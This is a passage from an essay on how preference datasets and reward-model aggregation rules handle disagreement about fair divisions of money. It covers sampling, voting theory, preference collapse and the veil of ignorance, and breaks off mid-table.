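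The participants came from 75 countries, but some countries supplied very few of them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) counts nine from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, while the United States and the United Kingdom supplied over 40% of the total. Kirk and colleagues found that one model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, random groups of 100 people also produced very different rankings, so some of these regional differences may be noise. It is clearer that individuals differ, since even people who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, preferred different answers.

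Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, covered only five countries, but in depth. Their dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how much raters disagree about the same request. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which may reveal some of the hidden context.

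The researchers also surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 other people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. Most of the answers differed in how traditional or secular they were, or in how much they stressed security over self-expression. People within each country disagreed a great deal, but the distributions of answers looked very similar across the five countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that requests such as "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" were too mundane to bring out national differences.

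PLURAL seems to contradict this. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey, and used AI models to turn their answers into about 500,000 comparisons. Each comparison consists of a request and two answers, one of which the respondent would presumably prefer. A simple program correctly identified which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using their original survey answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic comparisons, against 20% for guessing.

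Both results can be true. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another agree with a statement. Nationality then explains only 1% of the variance in answers, and someone who guesses a person's country from their answer will be right 55% of the time. With answers to 41 independent questions of this kind, they would be right about 74% of the time. So countries can have recognisable profiles even though most of the disagreement on any single question is between people from the same country. The survey behind PLURAL also asks about more divisive matters, such as whether men have more right to a job than women.

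| Dataset | Countries | People | Languages | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 75 | 1,500 | English, with about 1% in others | Ratings of answers in the participants' own conversations |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 | 3,603 | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Choices among four answers |
| PLURAL (Agarwal and colleagues) | 20 | 2,000 | English | Survey answers that AI models rewrote as comparisons |

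None of the three was designed to study how people divide things. PRISM's participants could have asked about it, but the topics Kirk and colleagues discuss, which range from abortion to recipes, don't include dividing money. Zhang and colleagues' ready-made prompts cover uses such as writing, travel and career advice, and their instructions for generating prompts excluded politics and human rights. Agarwal and colleagues come closest, because the benchmark they used to test their models includes a choice between merit-based and equal bonuses, but their training data doesn't include that question.

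To build the CoVal dataset, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank answers, then write and rate their own criteria for a good one. A criterion such as "it should consider who has medical bills" would reveal a concern for need that a ranking alone would hide. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) describes data for 22 Arab League countries. Annotators had to answer at least 80% of the inserted control questions correctly, which is a sensible check on attention or on knowledge of local customs. If the control questions were about fairness, however, the check could remove the people who disagree with the majority.

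### A better allocation question

A developer could replace the comparison about the bonus with something like this:

> Ana and Ben are colleagues in a warehouse. They have similar incomes and no debts. Yesterday each of them packed 50 boxes, and the owner has 600 to pay for the work. The owner drew lots to decide who should get the money, and Ana won. There is an envelope for each of them, and all 600 is now in Ana's. Neither has looked inside. You do not know them, and you will get none of the money.
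>
> 1. What would be a fair amount for each of them? Ana: ___ Ben: ___
> 2. Why do you think Ana came out ahead? Divide 100 points among effort, ability, chance and something else.
> 3. If the owner asked an AI assistant how to divide the money, what should it suggest? Ana: ___ Ben: ___

In the merit version, Ana packed 60 boxes and Ben 40, and the owner had decided to give the money to whoever packed more. Giving the numbers fixes a weakness of the sixty-country study, whose spectators never learned how much more productive the winner had been. A rater who believes in strict proportionality can write 360 and 240, while one who thinks the winner should take everything can write 600 and 0.

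In other versions, Ana and Ben are strangers, friends, siblings, or a compatriot and a foreigner. The starting split also varies, with all the money in Ana's envelope, 300 in each, or all of it still on the owner's desk. If many raters give Ana everything only when she already has it, they are probably reluctant to intervene. To require an active choice, the survey should leave both boxes blank and prevent the rater from continuing until they are filled in. The procedure should be the same in every country, unlike in the survey of Chinese and French students, where only the French had to click on the slider.

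The first question is about the norm, and the second is about the belief. Even raters who have just read about a lottery may put points on "something else", perhaps because they think Ana was meant to win. Raters may also adjust their beliefs to justify the division they have chosen, so half of them should get the belief question first.

The third question is included because the division a person considers fair can differ from the answer they want an assistant to give. Someone may think 300 each is fair and still want the assistant to respect the owner's lottery. The usual comparison task mixes these two judgments. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar separation when they tested their models. They asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which answer was more typical of their country's values, and separately which was closer to their own. One Japanese participant said that their society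 values harmony but that they personally prefer individual expression. A rater who answers for their country when the developer wants their own opinion may be repeating a stereotype.

A developer also learns more from asking raters for amounts than from asking them to pick between answers. Someone who writes 360 and 240 would presumably prefer an answer that suggests 400 and 200 to one that suggests 600 and nothing, so a single reply can replace many comparisons. The developer would still need some comparisons between complete answers, because raters also care about an answer's tone and reasons.

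### How many people to ask

The cost of all these versions adds up quickly. To estimate a share p with a margin of error m at 95% confidence, a developer needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

people. The worst case is p = 0.5, and a margin of 3 percentage points then takes 1,067 people, or roughly 1,070. Two sources of inequality, five relationships and three starting splits make 30 conditions. If each person answers one version, that comes to about 32,000 people per country, and about 1.9 million for sixty countries. Adding a version in which Ben has a medical bill would double both numbers. And the share of meritocrats is a difference between two shares, so even these samples would leave it with a margin of about 4.2 points.

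Giving each person ten versions saves money by cutting the number of people needed to about 3,200 per country. But someone who has just divided the proceeds of a lottery will notice when the next version mentions a contest, and may then distinguish between luck and merit more sharply. The developer should at least analyse everyone's first answer separately.

On a limited budget, asking a few people many questions is much worse than asking more people fewer questions. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) illustrates this with a benchmark in which three people rated the emojis that AI models chose for various sentences. Removing any one of the three could change which model came first. The paper estimates that 27 raters would make the results acceptably reliable with the existing 290 sentences, while with three raters even 500,000 sentences would not be enough.

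A better remedy is partial pooling, which uses the answers in similar conditions to improve the estimate for each one. Suppose 100 Brazilians judge the version with siblings, a lottery and an equal start. Their answers alone have a margin of almost 10 points. But the developer also knows how other Brazilians answered about siblings, about lotteries and about equal starts. A statistical model can describe the 30 conditions with just eight numbers: a baseline, one for the source, four for the relationship and two for the starting split. It then predicts the share in each condition and combines this prediction with what people in that condition actually answered:

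estimate = w × (observed share) + (1 − w) × (predicted share), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here σ²/n is the sampling variance of the observed share, and τ is how far the true shares typically lie from the predictions. With 100 people and a share near 50%, the sampling error is 5 points. If τ is also 5 points, w is one half. An observed share of 70% and a predicted share of 60% then give an estimate of 65%.

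How much this saves depends on τ. If τ is 2 points, meaning the true shares typically lie about 2 points from the predictions, 100 people per condition give a margin of about 3.6 points, ignoring any error in the predictions. That takes 3,000 people per country instead of 32,000. If τ is 5 points, the same sample gives a margin of about 7 points, a modest improvement on 10. The developer can estimate τ from the data.

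Agarwal and colleagues used a similar model, with separate terms for participants, questions and countries, to analyse their human evaluation. Such models pull unusual results toward the average, which is a drawback for fairness research. If people in one country treat siblings in a way that nobody else does, the model will make them look more typical than they are when the sample there is small. A larger sample would be wise wherever the observed and predicted shares are far apart.

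### Users, citizens or the people affected

Random sampling requires choosing a population to sample from. Zhang and colleagues aimed for raters who resembled the users of generative AI in each country. This makes sense for an assistant that splits restaurant bills, since users mostly bear the consequences of its advice, but less sense for one that ranks applicants for aid. There, the users are the charity's staff, while the consequences fall on the applicants, who may never have used an AI assistant.

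People have a stake in decisions that affect them, so an applicant with large debts has a reason to favour a ranking by debt. A developer can reduce this bias by having applicants in one town judge anonymous cases from another. For a public benefits office, a sample of all citizens seems more appropriate, because they pay for the benefits and share responsibility for the rules. I don't expect one sample to suit every use, so the records should show which population each judgment came from.

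Recruiting the intended people is also hard. In India, 69% of Zhang and colleagues' raters were men, 74% were aged 18 to 34, and about 82% had at least finished a post-secondary degree. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. All the raters needed some English, even to judge answers in Hindi, because the instructions were in English. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education. Meritocratic views are more common among richer people, so the imbalance in education could matter for allocation questions.

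Developers also have to choose how much weight to give each country. PLURAL has 100 people each from India and Iceland. If a developer pools them without adjustment, each resident of Iceland counts more than 3,000 times as much as each resident of India. Weighting by population would give China and India about 45% of the weight across the sixty countries that Almås and colleagues studied, compared with 3% if every country counted equally. The source of the inequality made the least difference in those two countries, so the choice of weights would noticeably change any "global" view of luck and merit.

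Equal samples are still useful for learning about each country with similar precision. Developers can collect them, keep the countries separate in the data, and choose weights when they combine the judgments.

### Minorities within countries

A model can also match a national average while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer equity. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

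Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when some people choose a model for others. They repeatedly drew small groups from their representative American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how others had rated it. Larger groups generally made better choices. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100, but worse for people who were not white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction might therefore prefer the all-white sample. Whichever model won, most people would have preferred another, since participants picked even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

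A proportional sample gives only a rough estimate of a small minority's views. A group that makes up 5% of the population will have about 53 members in a sample of 1,067, so the margin of error for that group is more than 13 percentage points. The developer can interview more of its members and then give each one less weight in the national figure. To do this, the developer has to decide which minorities to look for, and religion or caste may matter more for allocation norms than the age, gender and ethnicity that existing datasets try to balance.

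### Spending a limited budget

No developer can afford large samples of every group for every question. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a method for choosing which judgments to collect. AI models first predict how each person would answer each comparison. The developer then pays for real answers to some comparisons, perhaps 20%, and uses the predictions for the rest. The value of asking a person one more question is approximately

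e × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where e is how much the answer should reduce the error in that person's data, w is the priority the developer gives that person, and U is how accurately the data already represent them, from 0 to 1. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, sets how much the developer cares about people whom the data represent badly. When ρ is 1, the last factor drops out.

Suppose ρ is −5, and the data represent Ben with an accuracy of 0.75 and Ana with 0.90. The same reduction in error is then worth about twice as much for Ben as for Ana. If the developer has given double priority to a group that includes Ana, the reduction is worth almost the same for both. So the developer has to state openly how to trade off helping a chosen group against helping whoever is worst represented.

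Ding and colleagues tested this on synthetic people and on existing survey data. Without special concern for badly represented people, doubling the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of the people gave them more than a third of the questions and made their data 9 to 10 points more accurate, while the others' data became less accurate. When ρ was also set to −5, the chosen group still gained about 4 points compared with equal priorities, and the overall average fell by at most 0.2. Models trained on the synthetic people's data with 20% real answers achieved 75–86% of the gain in average accuracy from using all real answers.

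The priorities had much less effect on the trained models. Across the four settings that Ding and colleagues compared on two of their datasets, each measure of the models' accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points. The method seems good at finding informative questions, but there is little evidence so far that giving a group higher priority produces an assistant that understands it better. The priority group was also chosen at random, whereas people in a real minority may share views that AI models predict badly.

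This is a serious problem for fairness norms, because the method estimates its errors by comparing the predictions of several AI models. If all the models confidently predict that Malawians and Ugandans divide money alike, the expected error will be small and the method will select few people from either country. The sixty-country study suggests that this prediction would be wrong. A developer could guard against such shared mistakes by using part of the budget to survey a random sample in every country before the method selects the remaining respondents.

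A company can collect people's judgments without committing to follow them. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the intended behaviour. It adopted some of the changes suggested by the comparison, deferred others, and set some aside on principle or because they weren't feasible.

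## What happens to disagreement when judgments are combined in a reward model?

A developer who intends to follow people's judgments still has to aggregate them, which means using some rule to turn many people's judgments into one score or decision. Training a reward model is one way to do this, because the model gives each answer a single score no matter how much the raters disagreed.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers an assistant could give about dividing 6 dollars between a winner and a loser. The answers are 6–0, 4.50–1.50 and 3–3, the options from the sixty-country study. Fifty of the raters are meritocrats, 30 are egalitarians and 20 are libertarians. Assume everyone ranks the middle split second.

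| What the raters know | Rank 6–0 first | Rank 3–3 first |
|---|---|---|
| The winner was more productive | 70 (meritocrats and libertarians) | 30 (egalitarians) |
| The winner won a lottery | 20 (libertarians) | 80 (meritocrats and egalitarians) |
| Nothing, and half of each group imagine each cause | 45 | 55 |

The last row is the average of the other two. Averaging turns two clear majorities into a near tie, even though no rater has changed their mind about fairness.

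### One set of scores for everyone

The first section's formula for fitting scores is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

With many comparisons, spread equally over the three pairs, the best-fitting scores are as follows, with the middle split set at 0.

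| | 6–0 | 4.50–1.50 | 3–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Luck | −0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Cause unstated | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

A developer who trains on requests that don't state the cause of the gap gets a reward model that slightly favours 3–3 in every case. The model is wrong about which split the majority prefers when merit caused the gap, and it greatly understates the size of the majority when luck did. Stating the cause in the request would help, but adding raters would not, because the scores would only settle more precisely on the same values.

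*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, points out that the usual approach treats raters as interchangeable. It assumes that they share one set of underlying scores and that conflicting answers are noisy readings of those scores. In the merit case, it would treat the 30 egalitarians' answers as a 30% chance that any rater makes a mistake. But an egalitarian who sees the same pair again next week will probably choose 3–3 again.

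The comparisons themselves give some evidence against the assumption that the disagreement is noise. If it were noise, raters should agree less about similar answers than about very different ones. The fitted merit scores imply that 64% of raters prefer 6–0 to the middle split and 76% prefer 6–0 to 3–3. The actual figure is 70% in both cases, because the same 70 people choose 6–0 each time.

### The Borda count

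The fitted model gets both of those percentages wrong but their average right (64% and 76% average 70%). The average is right because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning must equal the average share of comparisons it actually won. If the two differed, raising or lowering the answer's score would improve the fit. Answers that win more often on average therefore get higher scores.

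Ranking options by how often they beat the others is a voting rule called the Borda count, after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In its usual form with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. In the merit case, 6–0 gets 140 points, the middle split gets 100 and 3–3 gets 60.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard preference learning combines judgments in this way whenever there is hidden context, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and that each answer's score can vary independently of the others.

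The Borda count agrees with the majority in all three versions of the example, but it can disagree in other cases. Suppose 55 raters rank 6–0 first, the middle split second and 3–3 last. The other 45 think the winner deserves more but not everything, so they rank the middle split first, 3–3 second and 6–0 last. A majority prefers 6–0 to either alternative, yet the middle split wins the Borda count by 145 points to 110. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count that reward models inherit.

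Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those a narrow majority likes best, which some would call a strength. The usual complaint is that it favours bland answers. An assistant trained this way might often recommend a moderate bonus for the best worker, both in places where most people want a large one and in places where most want none.

The result also depends on which answers are on the list, which is harder to defend. If the developer had left out 3–3, the same 100 raters would have chosen 6–0 over the middle split by 55 to 45, so adding an answer that nobody ranks first reverses the outcome. Adding a clumsier wording of the middle split would also reverse it if every rater preferred the better wording, because the better wording would then gain a win from every rater.

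This is a practical problem because language models routinely produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The developer then has to choose a measure of similarity, and one based on wording might treat "give Ana all of it" and "give Ben all of it" as near-copies.

Raters can also exploit the Borda count. In the unstated case, 3–3 gets 110 points, the middle split gets 100 and 6–0 gets 90. If eleven of the 45 raters who want 6–0 pretend to prefer the middle split, the middle split rises to 111 points and wins, a result all 45 prefer to 3–3. An organised group could do this if it knew roughly how everyone else was answering, but a single paid rater who sees random pairs and doesn't know the totals could hardly manage it.

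### Majority, average satisfaction and the worst-off group

The table shows what other rules would choose. For average satisfaction and the worst-off group, it assumes everyone rates their first choice 10, the middle split 5 and their last choice 0.

| Rule | Merit | Luck | Cause unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard reward model) | 6–0 | 3–3 | 3–3, narrowly |
| Majority | 6–0 | 3–3 | 3–3 |
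| Highest average satisfaction | 6–0 | 3–3 | 3–3, narrowly |
| Best for the worst-off group | 4.50–1.50 | 4.50–1.50 | 4.50–1.50 |

**Majority.** Developers often replace the raters' individual judgments with the majority's before training the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The rule is simple, and an answer that beats every other always comes first. But it ignores the size of each majority, so a win for 3–3 counts the same with 55 supporters as with 95.

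Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested what is lost by doing this with a different kind of judgment, ratings of toxicity. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to requests about gender, then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each way of handling disagreement lowered the models' toxicity.

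| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Majority voting did barely better than using one person's opinion. Part of the difference between methods probably comes from the amount of data, since raters disagreed about 85% of the answers and the last method dropped all of those. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves only one rating per answer. These results are evidence that majority voting wastes information, but only indirect evidence that it is unfair to minorities, because less toxicity doesn't mean fairer treatment of the groups that disagreed.

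**Average satisfaction.** Economists often judge a decision by people's average satisfaction, which takes account of how much each person cares. If everyone in the merit case cares equally, the averages are 7 for 6–0, 5 for the middle split and 3 for 3–3. If the 70 raters who prefer 6–0 instead care much less and rate the three answers 7, 6 and 5, the averages become 4.9, 5.7 and 6.5. The winner is then 3–3, even though every rater would still make the same choices between pairs.

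A developer who has only comparisons therefore can't tell these two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank answers correctly by average satisfaction. They describe a favourable case in which raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Disagreement about fairness doesn't fit this case, because raters differ much more about 6–0 than about the middle split.

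Their own example involves need. A company trains an assistant to help students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns not to mention the grants. This saves most users a moment, but poorer users miss information they need to pay for college.

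Asking raters for scores instead of choices would help. The main objections are that one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's, and that anyone who learns that strong feelings count has a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to infer strength of preference from ordinary comparisons, using a training method that lets it vary from one comparison to the next. On PRISM, the 75-country dataset, the method improved the average result across demographic groups without lowering the overall result. However, it estimates how much strength varies in the data as a whole, so it can't show that the egalitarians care more than the meritocrats.

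**The worst-off group.** A developer can instead choose the answer that is best for whichever group it satisfies least. The egalitarians score 0 with a 6–0 split, and the libertarians score 0 with 3–3. The middle split gives every group a 5, so it wins, although nobody ranks it first. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a 2024 method that works this way, MaxMin-RLHF, which learns one reward model per group and at each step trains the assistant on the lowest-scoring group's score.

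This rule protects a minority from getting its last choice every time. But it gives a group of 1% as much power as a group of 70%, so the result depends on who draws the groups. In the example, the rule also chooses the middle split whether merit or luck caused the gap, because some group always wants 6–0 and another always wants 3–3. Half of the raters are meritocrats, who think the cause is what matters, but the rule ignores it.

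### Impossibility theorems

It is natural to look for a rule without such faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
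- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, as adding 3–3 showed. Majority voting breaks the first, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the raters consider the 900 that Ana, Ben and Carl earned, and the raters split into three equal groups.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Equity | Equality | Need |
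| Group 2 | Equality | Need | Equity |
| Group 3 | Need | Equity | Equality |

Two thirds of raters prefer equity to equality, two thirds prefer equality to need, and two thirds prefer need to equity. Whichever division the assistant recommends, there is another that most raters prefer. Halpern and colleagues describe one response, a maximal lottery, which chooses at random using probabilities that no other lottery can beat on average in head-to-head votes. Here it gives each norm a one-in-three chance.

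In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a similar theorem about manipulation. If at least three options can win and no one person always decides, any rule that always picks a single winner without using chance will sometimes let a person get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. So a developer can't avoid the eleven raters' trick just by switching to another voting rule.

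These theorems are less of an obstacle when money is divided between two people. The possible divisions lie on a line from 6–0 to 0–6, and most people probably have a favourite point on it and like other divisions less the further away they are. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that when everyone's preferences have this shape, majorities can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The winner is the median favourite, and nobody can bring the median closer to their own favourite by lying about it. A developer who asks raters for amounts, as the previous section proposed, could take the median. The problems return with three recipients, because the possible divisions no longer lie on a line.

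A voter in an election can rank the candidates in any order, but a reward model has to compute its scores from features of the answers, which may rule out some orders. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three options on a line, which fits the three splits exactly. If the score is a constant times the winner's share, it either keeps rising or keeps falling from 3–3 to 6–0, so the middle split can never come first, even if all 100 raters prefer it.

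Adding features would solve this case. But researchers have shown that fitting the model can still violate a unanimous preference, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons and may fit them better overall by getting the unanimous one wrong. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, since developers often train the features too, but note that similar failures occur with richer families of models. Compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, Nasipuri and colleagues' method reduced the number of violated majority and unanimous preferences by only 16% on one set of real judgments.

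### Keeping the groups or the whole distribution

A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group. In the merit case, the meritocrats' and libertarians' models both score 6–0 higher, and the egalitarians' model scores 3–3 higher. In the luck case, the meritocrats' model also scores 3–3 higher. Separate models preserve the information, lost in the pooled scores, that only half the raters respond to the cause.

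Training a separate reward model for each group leaves each model with less data, and the developer has to decide who belongs in which group. Demographic categories are a poor substitute for views on fairness. Ali and colleagues measured how far raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed about toxicity, and the results ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Models that they trained on different groups' ratings differed by only 3 to 5 percentage points. A "Norwegian" reward model would likewise pool Norway's egalitarians with its meritocrats and hide the disagreement within the country.

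Halpern and colleagues describe a way to avoid fixed categories. The developer fits a small set of reward models and weights them so that their combined choices match the observed shares. In the merit case, one model with a weight of 70% and an opposite one with a weight of 30% would match perfectly. But merit comparisons alone can't separate the meritocrats from the libertarians, who make the same choices in them. To tell the two groups apart, the developer needs to know how the same person answered about both a lottery and a contest. The survey reports theoretical results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of people in a population, while one is not.

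Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single model but have it estimate a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer gets a mean and a variance. In the merit case, 6–0 and 3–3 would have wide ranges and the middle split a narrow one. The developer can then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

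On the 10–5–0 scale, r² is 0.36 in the luck case and 0.16 in the merit case, but only 0.01 when the cause is unstated. A developer who saw an r² of 0.01 would know that the data lacked something important, but not what.

The researchers tried this on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 when they combined the two without labels. They also tried cautious scoring, which gives each answer a score near the bottom of its range. With this scoring, another version of the model rated 13% of harmful answers above safe ones, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Caution suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. In the fairness example, cautious scoring would pick the middle split every time, for much the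 same reason as the worst-off rule.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the distribution of a population's answers without any survey data on those answers. The method divides a country into demographic groups, has an AI model write several perspectives for each group, and combines the predictions. The researchers tested three ways of weighting the groups on 28,763 pairings of a country with a survey question. With the largest of their four models, the average error (0 is a perfect match) was 0.284 when groups were weighted by population, and 0.276 both when they were weighted equally and when small groups got extra weight.

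Wu and colleagues found that the predictions were worse for groups with larger weights, which helps to explain why equal weights predict a population better than its actual proportions do. Their population weights were also rough, because they assumed that traits such as religion and education are unrelated. The result is therefore about prediction errors and does not show how much influence small groups ought to have.

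A full distribution is the most faithful record of the disagreement, but a manager who asks how to divide a bonus needs an answer, and the distribution doesn't supply one. The developer still has to choose whether to show several answers, pick one to suit the user or draw one at random.

### When several answers are acceptable

All of these rules start from data in which raters picked a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked twenty Malaysians to mark each answer as acceptable or not. The answers responded to 107 requests about local issues such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three answers to each request.

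For 79% of the requests, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority. Keeping only the most accepted answer would have discarded the others. The answers in the third position were the most accepted for only 14 requests, but a majority accepted them for 73. One request was about class bias in the use of *gaji buta*, a Malay expression for pay that someone collects without really working. All three participants accepted an answer that criticised institutional bias, and two of the three accepted each of the others.

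The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants marked 65% of all answers acceptable, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the requests would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure mostly shows that people accept many answers when they don't have to choose between them. It can't show that particular answers had hidden support. The sample was also very small and did not represent Malaysia.

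Even so, the format matters for fairness because people can accept a norm they don't prefer, as Adamovic's employees did. In the merit case, forced choices would show only a 70–30 conflict, even though perhaps 90 of the 100 raters would accept the middle split, 75 would accept 6–0 and 50 would accept 3–3.

### A comparison across countries

Srewa and colleagues trained small AI models to rank the possible answers to survey questions about politics, religion and technology from many countries. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched each country's ranking, and compared several rules for combining the countries' scores into a single reward during training.

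| Rule | Gemma-2-2B: average | Worst country | Llama-3.2-3B: average | Worst country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.461 | 0.434 | 0.363 | 0.351 |
| Average of all countries | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.526 | 0.417 |
| Worst-off country | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.431 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.487 |

Averaging made Gemma slightly better overall but clearly worse for the country it served least well. A developer who looked only at the average would have counted this as progress. The worst-off rule did better for that country than averaging did, but the country's score still ended lower than it started. Srewa and colleagues argue that this rule discards useful information because the model learns from only one country's score at each step.

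The paper's own method, adaptive weights, includes every country but gives more weight to those the model has matched badly so far. A country with a running score of 0.4 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.5. This method had the best results for both models when the groups were countries. It was less clearly the best for demographic groups within the United States, where the worst-off rule sometimes did slightly more for the lowest-scoring group.

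The comparison suggests that a developer can sometimes help the worst-served country without lowering the average. It is weak evidence about fairness norms, though. The models are far smaller than the ones people use, and another AI model predicted the country rankings they were judged against. A ranking of answers to a survey question can also partly satisfy several countries, whereas an assistant that recommends a single division of 6 dollars has less room for compromise.

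### How training turns a small majority into a uniform answer

A reward model with a near tie need not produce an assistant that is undecided. In the next stage, the developer trains the assistant to score well while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(λ × score)

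where λ is larger when the developer trains harder for score and penalises change less. Suppose the assistant recommends either 6–0 or 3–3, each half the time before training, and a share p of raters prefer 3–3. With only two answers, the gap between their scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). After training, the odds of 3–3 are therefore

(p / (1 − p))^λ

| λ | Assistant recommends 3–3 if 55% of raters prefer it | If 80% prefer it |
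|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% |

When λ is 1, the assistant's answers match the raters' shares, but when λ is 20, it gives the answer preferred by a 55% majority 98% of the time. In the unstated case, the other 45% would almost never see the answer they prefer, and many of them prefer it only because they imagined a contest where others imagined a lottery. Researchers call this narrowing "preference collapse."

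The result also depends on the assistant's earlier behaviour. If it recommended 6–0 in 80% of its answers before this training, a λ of 5 would raise 3–3 to only 41%, even though most raters prefer it. A λ of 10 would raise it to 65%. The final behaviour therefore mixes the raters' views with what the model learned from its original training text. The developer sets the proportions by choosing λ, perhaps without thinking of that choice as a decision about minorities.

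Some newer methods skip the scores and train the assistant to win comparisons against other possible assistants. Halpern and colleagues report that one of these, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction when the only data are anonymous comparisons. Without a penalty for change, it produces the maximal lottery, so it would preserve the three-way circle over equity, equality and need. But when one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks that answer. In the unstated case, the assistant would recommend 3–3 every time because 55 of 100 raters preferred it.

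Training less hard keeps more of the disagreement, but it also weakens the other qualities the developer wants from the reward model, such as accuracy and politeness. An assistant that reproduces a 55–45 split picks a side at random each time, so two managers who describe the same bonus in the same words could get opposite advice. Their employees might reasonably think that unfair, whichever norm they hold.

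## Can people who disagree about shares agree on a rule?

Voting and averaging combine the opinions people already have. Some researchers and developers have instead looked for procedures that lead people to agree on a rule. Ana, Ben and Carl may never agree on how to split this 900, but they might accept the same rule for splitting bonuses, especially if they had to choose it before knowing who would do the most work.

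### Choosing a rule without knowing your own position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. He thought they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, believed they would maximize average well-being.

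In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tested both predictions on groups of five students, using income in place of well-being. The students learned about four principles and practised applying them to examples like this one. The averages assume that the five income classes are the same size.

| Distribution | Lowest class | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
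| 1 | 12,000 | 13,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 32,000 | 21,600 |
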